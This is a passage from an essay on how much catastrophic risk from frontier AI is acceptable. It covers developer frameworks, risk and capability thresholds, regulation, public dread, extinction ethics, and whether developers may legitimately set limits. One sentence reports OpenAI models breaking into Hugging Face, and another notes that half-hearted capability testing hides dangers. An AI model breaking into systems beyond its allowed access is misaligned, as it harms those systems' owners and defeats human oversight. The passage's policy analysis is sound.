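But Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can climb if every developer considers only the risk its own model adds. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack starts at one in 10,000, and a rule forbids any release that would raise the current risk by more than 25%. If ten models are then released and each raises the current risk by 20%, every release complies with the rule, yet the risk ends up at about six in 10,000, because 1.2<sup>10</sup> is about 6.2. A rule that measured increases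 from the original risk would have blocked the second release, which would have taken the total to 44% above the start.

Two companies can also each use the other's model to justify keeping their own available. For example, either model alone might give terrorists a one-in-1,000 chance of a successful attack each year, while access to the second model would raise that chance by only one in 10,000. Each company could then truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would hardly help, even though withdrawing both would remove nearly all of the danger.

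A fixed baseline prevents this, but it becomes harder to use every year because nobody can observe what terrorists could do in 2026 with only the tools of 2021. A fixed baseline would also require a developer to hold back a model because of a danger that other companies had already created.

OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted compromises. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its requirements, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

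If Anthropic relies on this argument while it considers the industry's total risk high, it must also publish a comparison of its models and safeguards with those of competitors, a description of the benefits of continuing, and an account of what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms. Readers of its reports could therefore see the total risk rise, but the policy sets no level at which Anthropic must stop.

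Because each company's excuse depends on the others, solving the problem requires a shared limit. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants developers to agree on limits to how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. It did not say where the first limit should be. These limits would again be capability thresholds, so developers would still need a way to decide how much risk is acceptable at each step.

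### Would numbers help?

Koessler and colleagues argue that a risk threshold lets a company compare dangers, as well as giving it a principled basis for its capability thresholds. Suppose $10 million would cut the chance of a biological catastrophe by one in 10,000, or the chance of an equally deadly cyberattack by one in a million. A company that aims to reduce total risk should spend the money on reducing the biological risk. Separate capability thresholds for the two fields would not show this difference.

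Setting a numerical risk limit in advance can also help protect a company from its own motivated reasoning. By the time a model is ready, the company has spent a great deal of money on it, employees want to see it used, and a competitor may be about to release something similar. An executive deciding then whether a one-in-1,000 risk is acceptable has strong reasons to say yes, but would at least have to explain the change if they had publicly ruled out anything above one in 10,000 two years earlier.

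Capability thresholds offer less protection because their definitions are easier to adjust. In February 2026, Anthropic said that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for AI research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It has since rewritten that threshold more than once. One test is now whether AI has probably helped double the pace of AI progress. Since July, the threshold no longer counts as crossed if AI is speeding up research dramatically but other obstacles keep the overall pace steady.

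Anthropic says it changed the definition because the threshold should mark the start of runaway acceleration, which a steady pace would not show. This argument is sensible, but the company made the change while its models were approaching the threshold, and few outsiders could tell whether it made the limit more lenient. With a numerical limit, anyone could see that a change from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 made it more lenient.

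The main argument against using numbers is that the estimates are poor. Anthropic did not know about the gap in its classifier, and OpenAI did not know how capable its research model was. Any probabilities they had published beforehand would have left out what went wrong.

Uncertainty also makes it unclear what obeying a limit means. Suppose a company's experts are 90% sure that a model's risk of catastrophe is one in a million, but think there is a 10% chance that it is one in 100. Their most likely figure is 100 times below a limit of one in 10,000, but their average, about one in 1,000, is ten times above it. The average is the right figure for a decision about expected harm, but a company that wanted to release the model would be tempted to report the lower one. To make a limit useful, whoever sets it would have to specify which figure counts and who calculates it.

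A company can produce a low risk estimate without lying if it chooses the more optimistic assumption whenever the evidence is unclear. If this halves the probability at each of seven steps in a risk model, the final estimate falls by a factor of 128.

But capability tests have the same weakness. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step, though it thought this was unlikely to have hidden much capability. A developer that tests half-heartedly will find fewer dangerous capabilities, whether or not it means to. So the incentive to report good news is a reason for independent checks on both kinds of threshold, and only a weak reason to prefer capability thresholds.

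Using a risk threshold to set capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, seems the best course for now. It would let outsiders see how much risk a company meant to accept, without requiring a precise measurement of a new model's risk. Outside experts could also dispute the link between a capability and the risk it supposedly creates, which would expose mistakes. None of the five companies has taken the first step. In 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still treated the choice of criteria for acceptable risk as an open problem.

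### What the law requires

Governments have begun to require limits, but they mostly leave the level to the developer.

In the European Union, companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter must explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each systemic risk, they must define measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, and may add estimates of risk. They must leave a margin for error and may go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. The developer chooses the tiers, but the EU's AI Office can challenge that choice, and it has been able to enforce the Act with fines since August 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

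California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed. Since January 2026, these companies have had to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, including the thresholds they use. The state can fine a company that doesn't follow its own framework.

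The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The death toll is close to the one in HSE's criterion for major industrial accidents, but HSE also set a maximum frequency, while California left developers to choose how likely a catastrophe may be.

Anthropic and OpenAI address these legal duties in documents separate from their voluntary policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers the Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) describes its *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation for practices that go beyond the law. Regulators may therefore be unable to enforce some promises in the better-known voluntary policies.

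New York came closer to a public standard. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have banned the release of any model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", so a court could have decided that a developer had accepted too much risk. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. The amended law takes effect in January 2027 and leaves developers to set their own thresholds.

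Congress has not passed a law that sets an acceptable level of catastrophic risk from AI. OpenAI says it wants mandatory national safety rules and will support state laws until Congress acts. It has asked for rules based on models' capabilities, which would let the government decide which models need safeguards. Companies would still decide how much risk is acceptable once those safeguards are in place, unless Congress also set that limit.

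## Should public dread change where a limit is set?

A regulator could base a limit on AI risk solely on expected deaths, or it could demand more safety from AI than from an equally deadly activity that people dread less. The choice depends on whether dread reflects anything important that an estimate of deaths leaves out, which scholars have debated for decades.

### Fear that costs lives

Stephen Breyer, an American judge who later joined the Supreme Court, argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) that public alarm makes governments spend heavily on small risks and neglect larger ones. One of his examples was a toxic waste site in New Hampshire where no children played because it was a swamp. The site was already clean enough for children to eat a little of the soil on 70 days a year, and another $9.3 million of work would have raised that to 245 days. Breyer wanted a small group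 of civil servants, shielded from political pressure, to compare risks across the government and move money to where it would save the most lives.

Cass Sunstein, a law professor who later ran the White House office that reviews regulations, blames much of the problem on "probability neglect". When an outcome arouses strong feelings, people respond to how bad it is and hardly notice how likely it is. In an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, participants would pay a median of $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance.

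Fear can also lead to deaths. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,600 more road deaths in the following year. Sunstein therefore thinks experts should estimate risks and weigh the expected harm against the cost of reducing it.

The psychologists who defend lay judgments accept that people get facts wrong. *Judged frequency of lethal events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) found that people overestimate how often some causes of death occur and underestimate others, partly because some deaths are easier to remember or imagine. Participants couldn't correct for this even when told to. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) warned that faulty perceptions are likely to misdirect efforts to protect people, which is close to Breyer's complaint.

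### What a count of deaths leaves out

Slovic disagrees with Breyer and Sunstein about how much of the gap between experts and the public comes from such errors. The experts in his studies judged risk almost entirely by yearly deaths, while lay people also cared about how a risk arises and who bears it. So someone who calls nuclear power riskier than X-rays may still know which of the two kills more people.

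The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette argued in *Risk and Rationality* (1991) that people can reasonably reject a small risk if someone else imposes it on them or if the benefits go to other people. She also argued that experts make value judgments too, for example when they decide what to do when evidence is limited. In that situation, she would rather restrict a technology that turns out to be safe than allow one that turns out to be dangerous.

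Sabine Roeser, a Dutch philosopher, thinks that feelings such as sympathy and indignation can draw attention to moral facts that a calculation misses. If a factory hides a leak from its neighbours, their anger at the deception can be justified even if the leak was too small to hurt anyone. Roeser also expects people to examine their emotions critically, since fears can be mistaken. A fear of flying based on a false belief about crashes should change when the belief is corrected.

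### Do people's values shape what they think is dangerous?

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, doubts that anyone can separate facts from values this neatly. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) describe "cultural cognition", people's tendency to form factual beliefs about a risk that express their cultural view of the activity. Someone who admires business and dislikes regulation may sincerely believe that a chemical is harmless, while a neighbour who distrusts big companies may just as sincerely believe that it causes cancer. Their disagreement about the chemical may really be about what kind of society they want.

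Kahan and Slovic think that experts' judgments also reflect their worldviews, and that a democracy can't simply dismiss public fears as bad reasoning. Sunstein replied that cultural cognition is mostly another form of bad reasoning. Officials must respect people's values, he wrote, but it is "hardly undemocratic for them to ignore people's errors of fact". Most decision scientists came to accept Sunstein's explanation, according to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Is cultural cognition an instance of “bounded rationality”?* Kahan still rejects it. In his research on climate change, people who were better with numbers were more divided along cultural lines, which would be surprising if the divisions came from poor reasoning.

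Worry about AI may also be splitting along political lines. YouGov found that liberals and conservatives were about equally worried in 2023 that AI would end humanity, but by 2026 liberals were 17 points more worried. Both groups lived through the same three years of AI progress, so culture or party loyalty probably explains part of the gap.

Sunstein is right that a belief doesn't become true because it expresses someone's values. If a dam is sound, residents who distrust its owner are still wrong to think it will burst. But his rule works only if officials can tell which beliefs are errors. They can do that for road deaths but not for extinction from AI, where experts' estimates range from well under 1% to more than 90%.

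### Mistakes, values and uncertainty

Dread and unfamiliarity combine values, uncertainty and plain mistakes, and each needs a different response. A value can be a reason to change the limit itself. Uncertainty is a reason to be careful with the risk estimate compared with the limit. A mistake should affect neither the limit nor the estimate.

The weight people give to voluntariness mostly reflects their values. Suppose a climber has a one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year from climbing, and a villager has the same chance of dying because of a reservoir above her house. The climber chose his risk, enjoys it and can stop tomorrow, so it is reasonable to demand more from the reservoir's owner than from the mountain's owner. Sunstein objects that voluntariness is a matter of degree and often depends on how much a person would have to give up to avoid the risk. The villager, for example, could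 move. But nobody could avoid a global AI catastrophe, whatever they gave up, so that risk is involuntary by his test too.

This value can also count against a strict limit. Patients don't choose to get cancer, and a limit that delays a cure leaves them exposed to it for longer. People who think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one will give the patients' claim less weight than people who reject that distinction.

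People's sense of control is partly mistaken. Most drivers think they are better than average, so many of them must feel safer at the wheel than they are. Real control reduces risk, and a driver who never drinks is safer than the average driver. But a good estimate of her risk already reflects this, so a special allowance for control would count it twice. Similarly, if nobody can shut down an AI model, a catastrophe is more likely and more severe, so that belongs in the risk estimate rather than in a separate allowance.

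Fairness is a value that expected deaths don't measure. If 1,000 people each face a one-in-1,000 risk of death, the expected toll is the same as if an official picked one person to die. Fairness also depends on who benefits. The owners of an AI company stand to gain far more from its next model than a farmer who has never used one, yet a catastrophe could kill both. The company could reduce this unfairness by sharing its profits more widely, but that would not make the model safer.

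Newness is mainly evidence of uncertainty. A new technology has no long safety record, so the true risk could be far from the best guess. Disliking it only because it is new is still a mistake. Suppose experts can say only that a model's risk of catastrophe lies between one in a million and one in 1,000. One very cautious rule, called maxmin expected utility, judges each option by its worst expected result within that range, so the developer would treat the risk as one in 1,000. A milder rule gives some weight to both ends of the range. With equal weights, the developer would treat the risk as about one in 2,000.

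Risk estimates for AI may not be even that precise. Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, classes extinction from AI as a danger that we know is possible but whose probability we can't state or reliably compare with others. He writes that experts offer figures but would readily agree that these are guesses. In such cases, he suggests considering whether to wait for more information or choose an option that is easy to change later. The need for either should lessen as evidence comes in, even if the limit stays the same.

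### Ann, Bob and the price of equality

Catastrophic potential is the hardest characteristic to classify. When a train accident at Kaprun killed 155 people, Austria held two days of national mourning. In 2010, 552 people died on Austrian roads, and few people would call that a catastrophe. If each death matters equally, it is hard to see why 155 deaths in one accident should be worse than 155 deaths in separate accidents.

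Ralph Keeney, an American decision analyst, showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that an aversion to catastrophe conflicts with another attractive aim, which is to spread risk equally. Stefánsson illustrates the problem with two people, Ann and Bob. A government has to choose between these policies:

| Policy | Both die | One dies | Nobody dies | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann bears all the risk and will certainly die | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 |
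| Ann and Bob each have a separate 50% risk | 25% | 50% | 25% | 1 |

Sharing the risk is fairer to Ann, but it creates a one-in-four chance that both will die. To see why nobody can have it both ways, let one death count as 1 unit of harm and two deaths as *x* units. The expected harm is 1 if Ann bears the risk alone and

(0.5 × 1) + (0.25 × *x*)

if they share it. Sharing is better only if *x* is less than 2, which means that two deaths together are less than twice as bad as one. An aversion to catastrophe requires the opposite, that *x* is more than 2. If *x* is 3, for example, sharing the risk has an expected harm of 1.25, and the government should let Ann die.

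Keeney proved this result for any number of people. One of the proof's two assumptions is that the government cares only about the number of deaths. A government that also objected to singling Ann out could spread the risk for that reason and still consider two deaths more than twice as bad as one. It would then have to decide how much extra risk of two deaths to accept for the sake of fairness.

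Keeney also assumed that the individual risks are independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, show that the conflict can disappear without this assumption. Suppose that Ann's risk starts at 50% and Bob's at 25%, and the government equalises them:

| Ann's risk | Bob's risk | How the risks are related | Both die | One dies | Nobody dies |
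|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | Independent | 12.5% | 50% | 37.5% |
| 37.5% | 37.5% | Independent | 14.1% | 46.9% | 39.1% |
| 37.5% | 37.5% | They never die together | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| 37.5% | 37.5% | They always die together | 37.5% | 0% | 62.5% |

As Keeney said, if Ann's and Bob's risks are independent, making them equal makes it slightly more likely that both die. If Ann and Bob can never die together, the government gets both more equality and a lower risk of catastrophe.

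Human extinction is like the last row with eight billion people in it. The risk is as catastrophic as possible, but a concern for equal risk gives no reason to worry about it because everyone shares it equally. This matters when borrowing a limit from another industry. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, treats a one-in-a-million yearly risk to an individual as broadly acceptable. A limit on individual risk set at that level would allow about 8,000 deaths every year if eight billion people each faced the risk independently. It would also allow a one-in-a-million chance each year of everyone dying if they all faced the risk together.

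### Is one large accident worse than many small ones?

People can dread a potentially catastrophic hazard without wanting regulators to give large accidents extra weight. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) reviews studies in which people chose between policies with the same expected number of deaths. Of the 19 results it lists, 13 showed a preference for the more catastrophic option, three showed an aversion to it and three were mixed.

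The wording explains some of this. In a problem posed by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. When the options described deaths, 78% of participants preferred a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die to the certain death of 400. When the same options described lives saved, 72% preferred to save 200 people for certain. A gamble also offers a chance that nobody will die, so people may choose it for that reason and still think large accidents are especially bad.

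Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott found an exception when they tested Keeney's conflict directly. In *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982), they asked people to compare the certain death of one person in a group with a small independent risk to everyone in it. Most answered as people averse to catastrophe would. But the victim was unidentified, so participants didn't have to condemn anyone in particular. Most of the studies also involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, and all were hypothetical, so they are weak evidence of what people would want for an AI catastrophe.

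Sunstein distrusts public fear, but he thinks some catastrophes deserve extra weight. He compares three problems, each with 200 expected deaths: a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people will die, a 50% chance that 400 will die, and the certain death of 200. He would deal with the threat to 200 million first, because losing about two-thirds of the American population would be more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. He worries that officials would often put that threat last.

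Whether it is worse for people to die together depends on what else is lost. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and have four aircraft to choose from. One aircraft has a fatal defect, but nobody knows which. Each person has a one-in-four chance of dying whatever they do. If each takes a different aircraft, one will certainly die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a three-in-four chance that all will live, and if they die, none of them will be left to grieve. Flying together seems better. The American president and vice president have an equally good reason for flying separately, since the country would lose both leaders if they died in the same crash.

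*Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1984) makes a related argument. Some analysts had proposed measuring an accident's social cost by raising its death toll to a power greater than 1. The paper objects that no formula based only on deaths can work, because much of an accident's impact comes from its signal value, or what it leads people to expect next. Three Mile Island, for example, caused no known immediate deaths, so the formula would put its social cost at zero.

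Such a formula can also lead to more deaths. Suppose a regulator has enough money to prevent either one accident that would kill 1,000 people or 2,000 separate deaths. If the formula raises the number of deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2, the accident counts as about 4,000 deaths, so the regulator would prevent it and allow the 2,000 separate deaths. Slovic and his co-authors recommended that analysts directly predict the wider effects of accidents, such as lost trust, closed plants and new rules.

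This seems right for most accidents, and it answers part of the case for steep limits on large ones. It also means that an AI incident with no deaths, such as the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face, can be an important warning. But a warning is useful only to survivors, so giving extinction extra weight needs a different justification.

### Why extinction differs from many separate deaths

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the difference between the first two is greater than the difference between the last two. He thought the second difference was greater, because the surviving 1% could rebuild civilisation and have descendants for a very long time.

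With eight billion people, the war that kills 99% causes 7.92 billion deaths, and killing everyone adds only 80 million. Counting only people alive today, the first loss is 99 times as large as the second. But *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that humanity's future could contain at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives, more than a million times the number of people alive now. If those lives count even slightly, the last 80 million deaths matter most, because they would prevent all of them.

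Schubert and colleagues tested Parfit's prediction on people in Britain and the United States. They used a catastrophe that killed 80% of people instead of 99%, to make recovery more plausible, and did not say what caused it. About five in six participants who saw this version ranked the outcomes as Parfit expected, with no catastrophe best and extinction worst. Those participants then said which difference was greater. Other groups saw different versions, and these are the shares who thought the step to extinction was the greater one:

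| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile but do not die | 47% | 29% |
| Participants are reminded of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants will have a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

Parfit was right about most people. Changing the figure from 99% to 80% strengthens this result, because the step to extinction now involves 1.6 billion deaths instead of 80 million, and most participants still considered that the smaller difference.

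Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and tend to forget the future. The reminder roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, which supports this conclusion. However, it also hinted at what the researchers considered important, and even then no more than half of the participants agreed with Parfit. Some may have thought about the future and decided it matters less. A separate survey asked Americans whether an additional happy person makes the world better, and their average answer was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, close to the midpoint of 4. People who reject that idea have less reason to mourn lives that never begin, though they can still regret the end of science, art and everything else people had hoped to pass on.

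### What does each view imply for a limit on AI risk?

Breyer's civil servants could reach a very strict limit by counting only expected harm and giving dread no weight, as long as they took the probability of extinction seriously. A one-in-10,000 chance of human extinction amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. At the $10 million per life that American regulators commonly use, a model with that risk would have to bring benefits worth more than $8 trillion.

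Slovic, Shrader-Frechette and Roeser would go further, because the risk is involuntary and its benefits are unevenly shared. Their arguments support a stricter limit than expected deaths alone would justify, but don't show whether it should be twice or 100 times as strict. Those arguments also raise the question of whether anyone may impose such a risk without consent, however strict the limit.

Kahan's view implies that no limit will look neutral. If supporters present a limit as a way to restrain powerful companies, people who admire those companies may decide that the danger is exaggerated. In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) see the difficult task as finding procedures that are both rational and respectful of different worldviews. They concede that expert cost–benefit analysis may keep a divisive cultural fight out of the law.

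On Parfit's argument, extinction needs a separate limit, much stricter than one set by scaling a limit on smaller disasters in proportion to deaths. But if a regulator counted every future life, the risk of extinction would outweigh everything else. With 10<sup>16</sup> future lives at stake, a one-in-10-billion chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of a million lives, and no developer could show that its model was that safe. A regulator could accept that extinction is uniquely bad without multiplying its probability by a guess at the number of future lives.

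Public fear might make a limit looser, although the argument so far assumes that any effect would be to make it stricter. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked Americans how likely human extinction is this century from any cause. The median answer was 5%. The median participant also said that extinction would have to be 30% likely before preventing it should be society's highest priority. In China, the figures were 15% and 40%. When another group of Americans ranked eight issues, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

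A 5% chance that everyone will die means 400 million expected deaths, so these priorities are hard to defend by counting lives. Of the participants, 92% said that humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, so most didn't think the problem was hopeless. When Coleman and colleagues first asked some people about a risk to a city of one million, the median probability they required for extinction was 9.5% rather than 20%, but their ranking of extinction against other problems hardly changed. A short course in expected value didn't change participants' priorities either.

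People may have reasons these questions didn't cover, such as a belief that those who are suffering now should come first. The 5% is also hard to reconcile with the 15% Rethink Priorities found for AI alone, so neither figure is a firm belief. The same participants thought the world should spend 11% of its income on preventing extinction and believed it was spending 2%, so they don't seem indifferent. But if Schubert and colleagues are right that people tend to forget the future, many people probably do fear extinction too little. Sunstein's reason for distrusting public fear would then support a stricter limit on AI than the public demands.

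## Can a limit chosen by an AI developer be legitimate?

A regulator that gives public fear too much or too little weight can at least point to the law that put it in charge. An AI developer that sets its own limit has no such law behind it. The argument against letting developers decide has four premises:

1. Frontier AI imposes a risk of death on people who did not agree to it.
2. How much of that risk is acceptable is a value judgment that technical knowledge does not settle.
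3. Anyone who makes this judgment for other people needs authority from them, or a procedure that they could not reasonably reject.
4. A developer has no such authority, and it gains from a lax limit.

If all four are true, even a careful, well-liked developer has no right to decide how much risk everyone else must bear.

People can accept this argument without expecting AI to cause extinction. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, call existential risks "speculative", but still object that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over life-and-death decisions that need democratic deliberation. They are especially worried about military uses of AI, where they think talk of an arms race has weakened safety standards.

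### Have people agreed to the risk?

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge just as it begins to lift. The driver asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would say no, but the driver did seek their consent. Writing shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, Häggström points out that Sam Altman, by contrast, had asked few, if any, of the world's eight billion people for permission to risk their lives.

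People who use a developer's chatbot accept only the risks they could avoid by not using it, such as bad advice. A developer might argue that they also consent to the risk of a catastrophe, but giving up the chatbot would protect nobody from one. Consent to an operation is different because the patient can avoid its risks by refusing.

*Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) describes how residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets in 2018. Anyone who rode in the cars had accepted some risk of a crash, but a ten-year-old boy whom one nearly hit had not. His family complained that the company "didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test".

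People may agree through their governments, which know that companies are releasing these models and allow it. This reply is better because citizens rarely vote on one technology at a time. But Häggström thinks democratic consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it. In The Argument's poll, few American voters ranked AI among their top issues, and most of the people an American model could harm can't vote in the United States.

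### Can experts work out how much risk is acceptable?

A developer's engineers aren't necessarily the best people to judge how much risk is worth taking, even if they are the best people to estimate a model's risk.

Physicists on the Manhattan Project faced both questions. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some of them worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three physicists concluded that this was very unlikely, but in their report, dated 1946, they called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The project had gone ahead with the test anyway. The physicists were right about the atmosphere, and nobody else could have made a better estimate. But they could not determine from nuclear physics what chance of ending all life was worth taking to test a bomb.

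Well-informed people also disagree about how much risk from AI is acceptable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would not halt AI development if its risk of causing human extinction were below 2%, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Someone could share Aaronson's beliefs about those dangers and still find 2% far too high. Häggström won't name an acceptable level, but says that it is far below the present risk, which he puts at 10% or more. He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, since 35 releases with an independent 2% risk each would make extinction more likely than not.

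A mathematical rule would not remove the value judgment, because someone has to choose the rule. Suppose the rule is to minimise expected deaths. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who wrote the entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives two cases in which a reasonable person might disobey it:

| Choice | Expected deaths | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| A 1-in-1,000 chance that one person dies, or a 1-in-100,000 chance that 50 people die | 0.001 or 0.0005 | Risk the larger disaster |
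| A 90% risk of death for one person, or a 1% risk for each of 100 people | 0.9 or 1 | Put nearly all the danger on one person |

People who reject these answers do so because they care about avoiding disasters or sharing risks fairly, not because they have miscalculated. Measuring an AI model cannot show that they are wrong to care about these things.

Experts can also overlook the possibility that they are wrong. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson writes that, for everyone else, this possibility may be the largest part of the risk. If a developer puts a model's risk at one in a million, someone who thinks there is even a 1% chance that it is really one in 100 should treat the risk as about 100 times the developer's estimate.

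### Why developers don't need everyone's permission

If developers needed consent from every person they put at risk, so would drivers. As Hansson points out, any resident of a town could then stop everyone else from driving there. With AI, any one of eight billion people could block a model that would cure cancer. Häggström agrees that giving everyone a veto would halt technological progress.

One way to avoid this is to require consent only for large risks. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm has to be before it no longer violates a person's rights. He doubted that any cut-off would be convincing, because there is no such cut-off for theft, where stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights.

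Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, gives further reasons to doubt a cut-off. In one example, a man has 100,000 revolvers, all empty except one, which has a bullet in one of its six chambers. He picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, points it at his sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger for fun. The chance of killing her is one in 600,000. If people had a right only against risks above one in 500,000, he would not have violated hers. Yet the police should certainly stop him, though they should not stop him from making toast, which also carries a tiny risk of a fire that kills her.

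A cut-off for each person's risk also gives people a reason to spread danger widely. In an example Smith borrows, a man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he dumps it in a pond he shares with one neighbour, she has a one-in-1,000 chance of harm. If he dumps it in a river, each of a million people downstream has a one-in-a-million chance. A cut-off between these two figures would forbid the pond and allow the river, even though the river gives a 63% chance of harming at least one person. A global AI model is closer to the river case because it spreads risk across many people.

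A low probability is not enough to justify a risk. Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, which can be overridden if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving can meet this condition because people endangered by other drivers may drive too, and even those who don't drive benefit from ambulances and deliveries.

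AI could conceivably benefit the people it puts at risk enough to make the risk worthwhile for each of them. A farmer who has never used AI, for example, might get better medicine because of it. In the philosophical literature, this is the most promising way for a developer to justify imposing a risk, because the developer would not have to ask each person first. But the benefits would have to reach people like the farmer, and today she has no way to make sure that they do.

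### Rules that nobody could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon, another American philosopher, offers a different test in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), where he argues that an act is wrong if principles "that no one could reasonably reject" would forbid it. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, explains that people may object to a principle only because of its effect on an individual, and may not add up the objections of a whole group. An objection is unreasonable if every alternative would burden someone else much more. For example, nobody may kill Bob to spare ten million people a slight discomfort, since his death is worse than anything that would happen to any one of them.

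Scanlon's followers disagree about how to apply this to risk. Endörfer discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. He and ten million others like him each have a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of being hit by debris from an aircraft. Philosophers who judge the risk before anything happens say Jeb's objection is weak because his chance of injury is so small. Those who judge it by its expected results say that about ten people will be badly hurt and that each of them could reject a rule that allows flying, which seems to imply that air travel is wrong.

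Endörfer suggests compensation as a compromise. If Jeb loses an arm worth $1 million after facing a one-in-a-million chance of losing it, it would be callous to offer him only the one dollar that the chance was worth. He should get the full $1 million, and society can then keep using aircraft.

This compromise fails for the worst AI risks. A catastrophe that killed a million people would call for $10 trillion in compensation at the usual American figure of $10 million per life, and no developer could pay that. After human extinction, no one would be left to pay or receive compensation.

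Scanlon's test could also permit a risk of extinction more readily than a risk of scattered accidents, which is hard to believe. If eight billion people each had a separate one-in-10,000 chance of dying because of AI, about 800,000 of them would die, and any of those victims could reject the rule that allowed it. If there were instead a one-in-10,000 chance of everyone dying at once, there would most likely be no victims. Endörfer thinks that even philosophers who judge risks by their expected results might discount a harm that nobody is likely to suffer. The test was designed for conflicts between individuals and may not be much use when everyone faces the same disaster.

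People can also die because a release is delayed, and they haven't consented to the delay either. Suppose that releasing a model now would raise a cancer patient's chance of survival by one percentage point but expose everyone to a one-in-10,000 risk of death. She has about 100 times as much at stake as anyone else. Because the others aren't allowed to add their risks together to form a stronger objection, she could apparently reject a rule that forbids the release.

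The patient's claim is serious, but it doesn't automatically justify a general release. Scanlon's test compares each rule with the alternatives, and one alternative might be to give hospitals access to the model while keeping it from the public. Her case shows that whoever decides will impose a loss on somebody. Lack of consent therefore counts against both release and delay, so it can't settle the matter in favour of delay. People can reasonably demand a fair way to decide instead.

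### Living at the mercy of a careful company

Maheshwari and Nyholm think imposing a risk can be wrong even if nobody gets hurt. They draw on republican philosophers, who hold that people are unfree whenever someone else has unchecked power over them. A slave whose kind master lets him do whatever he likes is still unfree, because the master could stop him. By the same reasoning, people whose safety depends on a company's goodwill are unfree even if the company behaves well.

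A developer can set a very strict limit and still leave the people exposed to the risk with no control over it. The developer might choose one in a million this year and change it to one in 10,000 next year because a competitor is catching up, and those people couldn't stop the change. Democratic governments also impose risks without unanimous consent, but voters can replace them, courts can overrule them, and residents can question officials at an inquiry, as they did over nuclear power at Hinkley Point.

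Even ordinary companies face outside checks on their power to endanger people. A bakery decides how often to clean its ovens, but health inspectors can close it and its neighbours can sue. These checks weaken the objection that this standard is too demanding because nearly every company has some unchecked power to endanger people. The greater the possible harm, the less reasonable it is to rely on a company's conscience.

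### Who gains from a lax limit?

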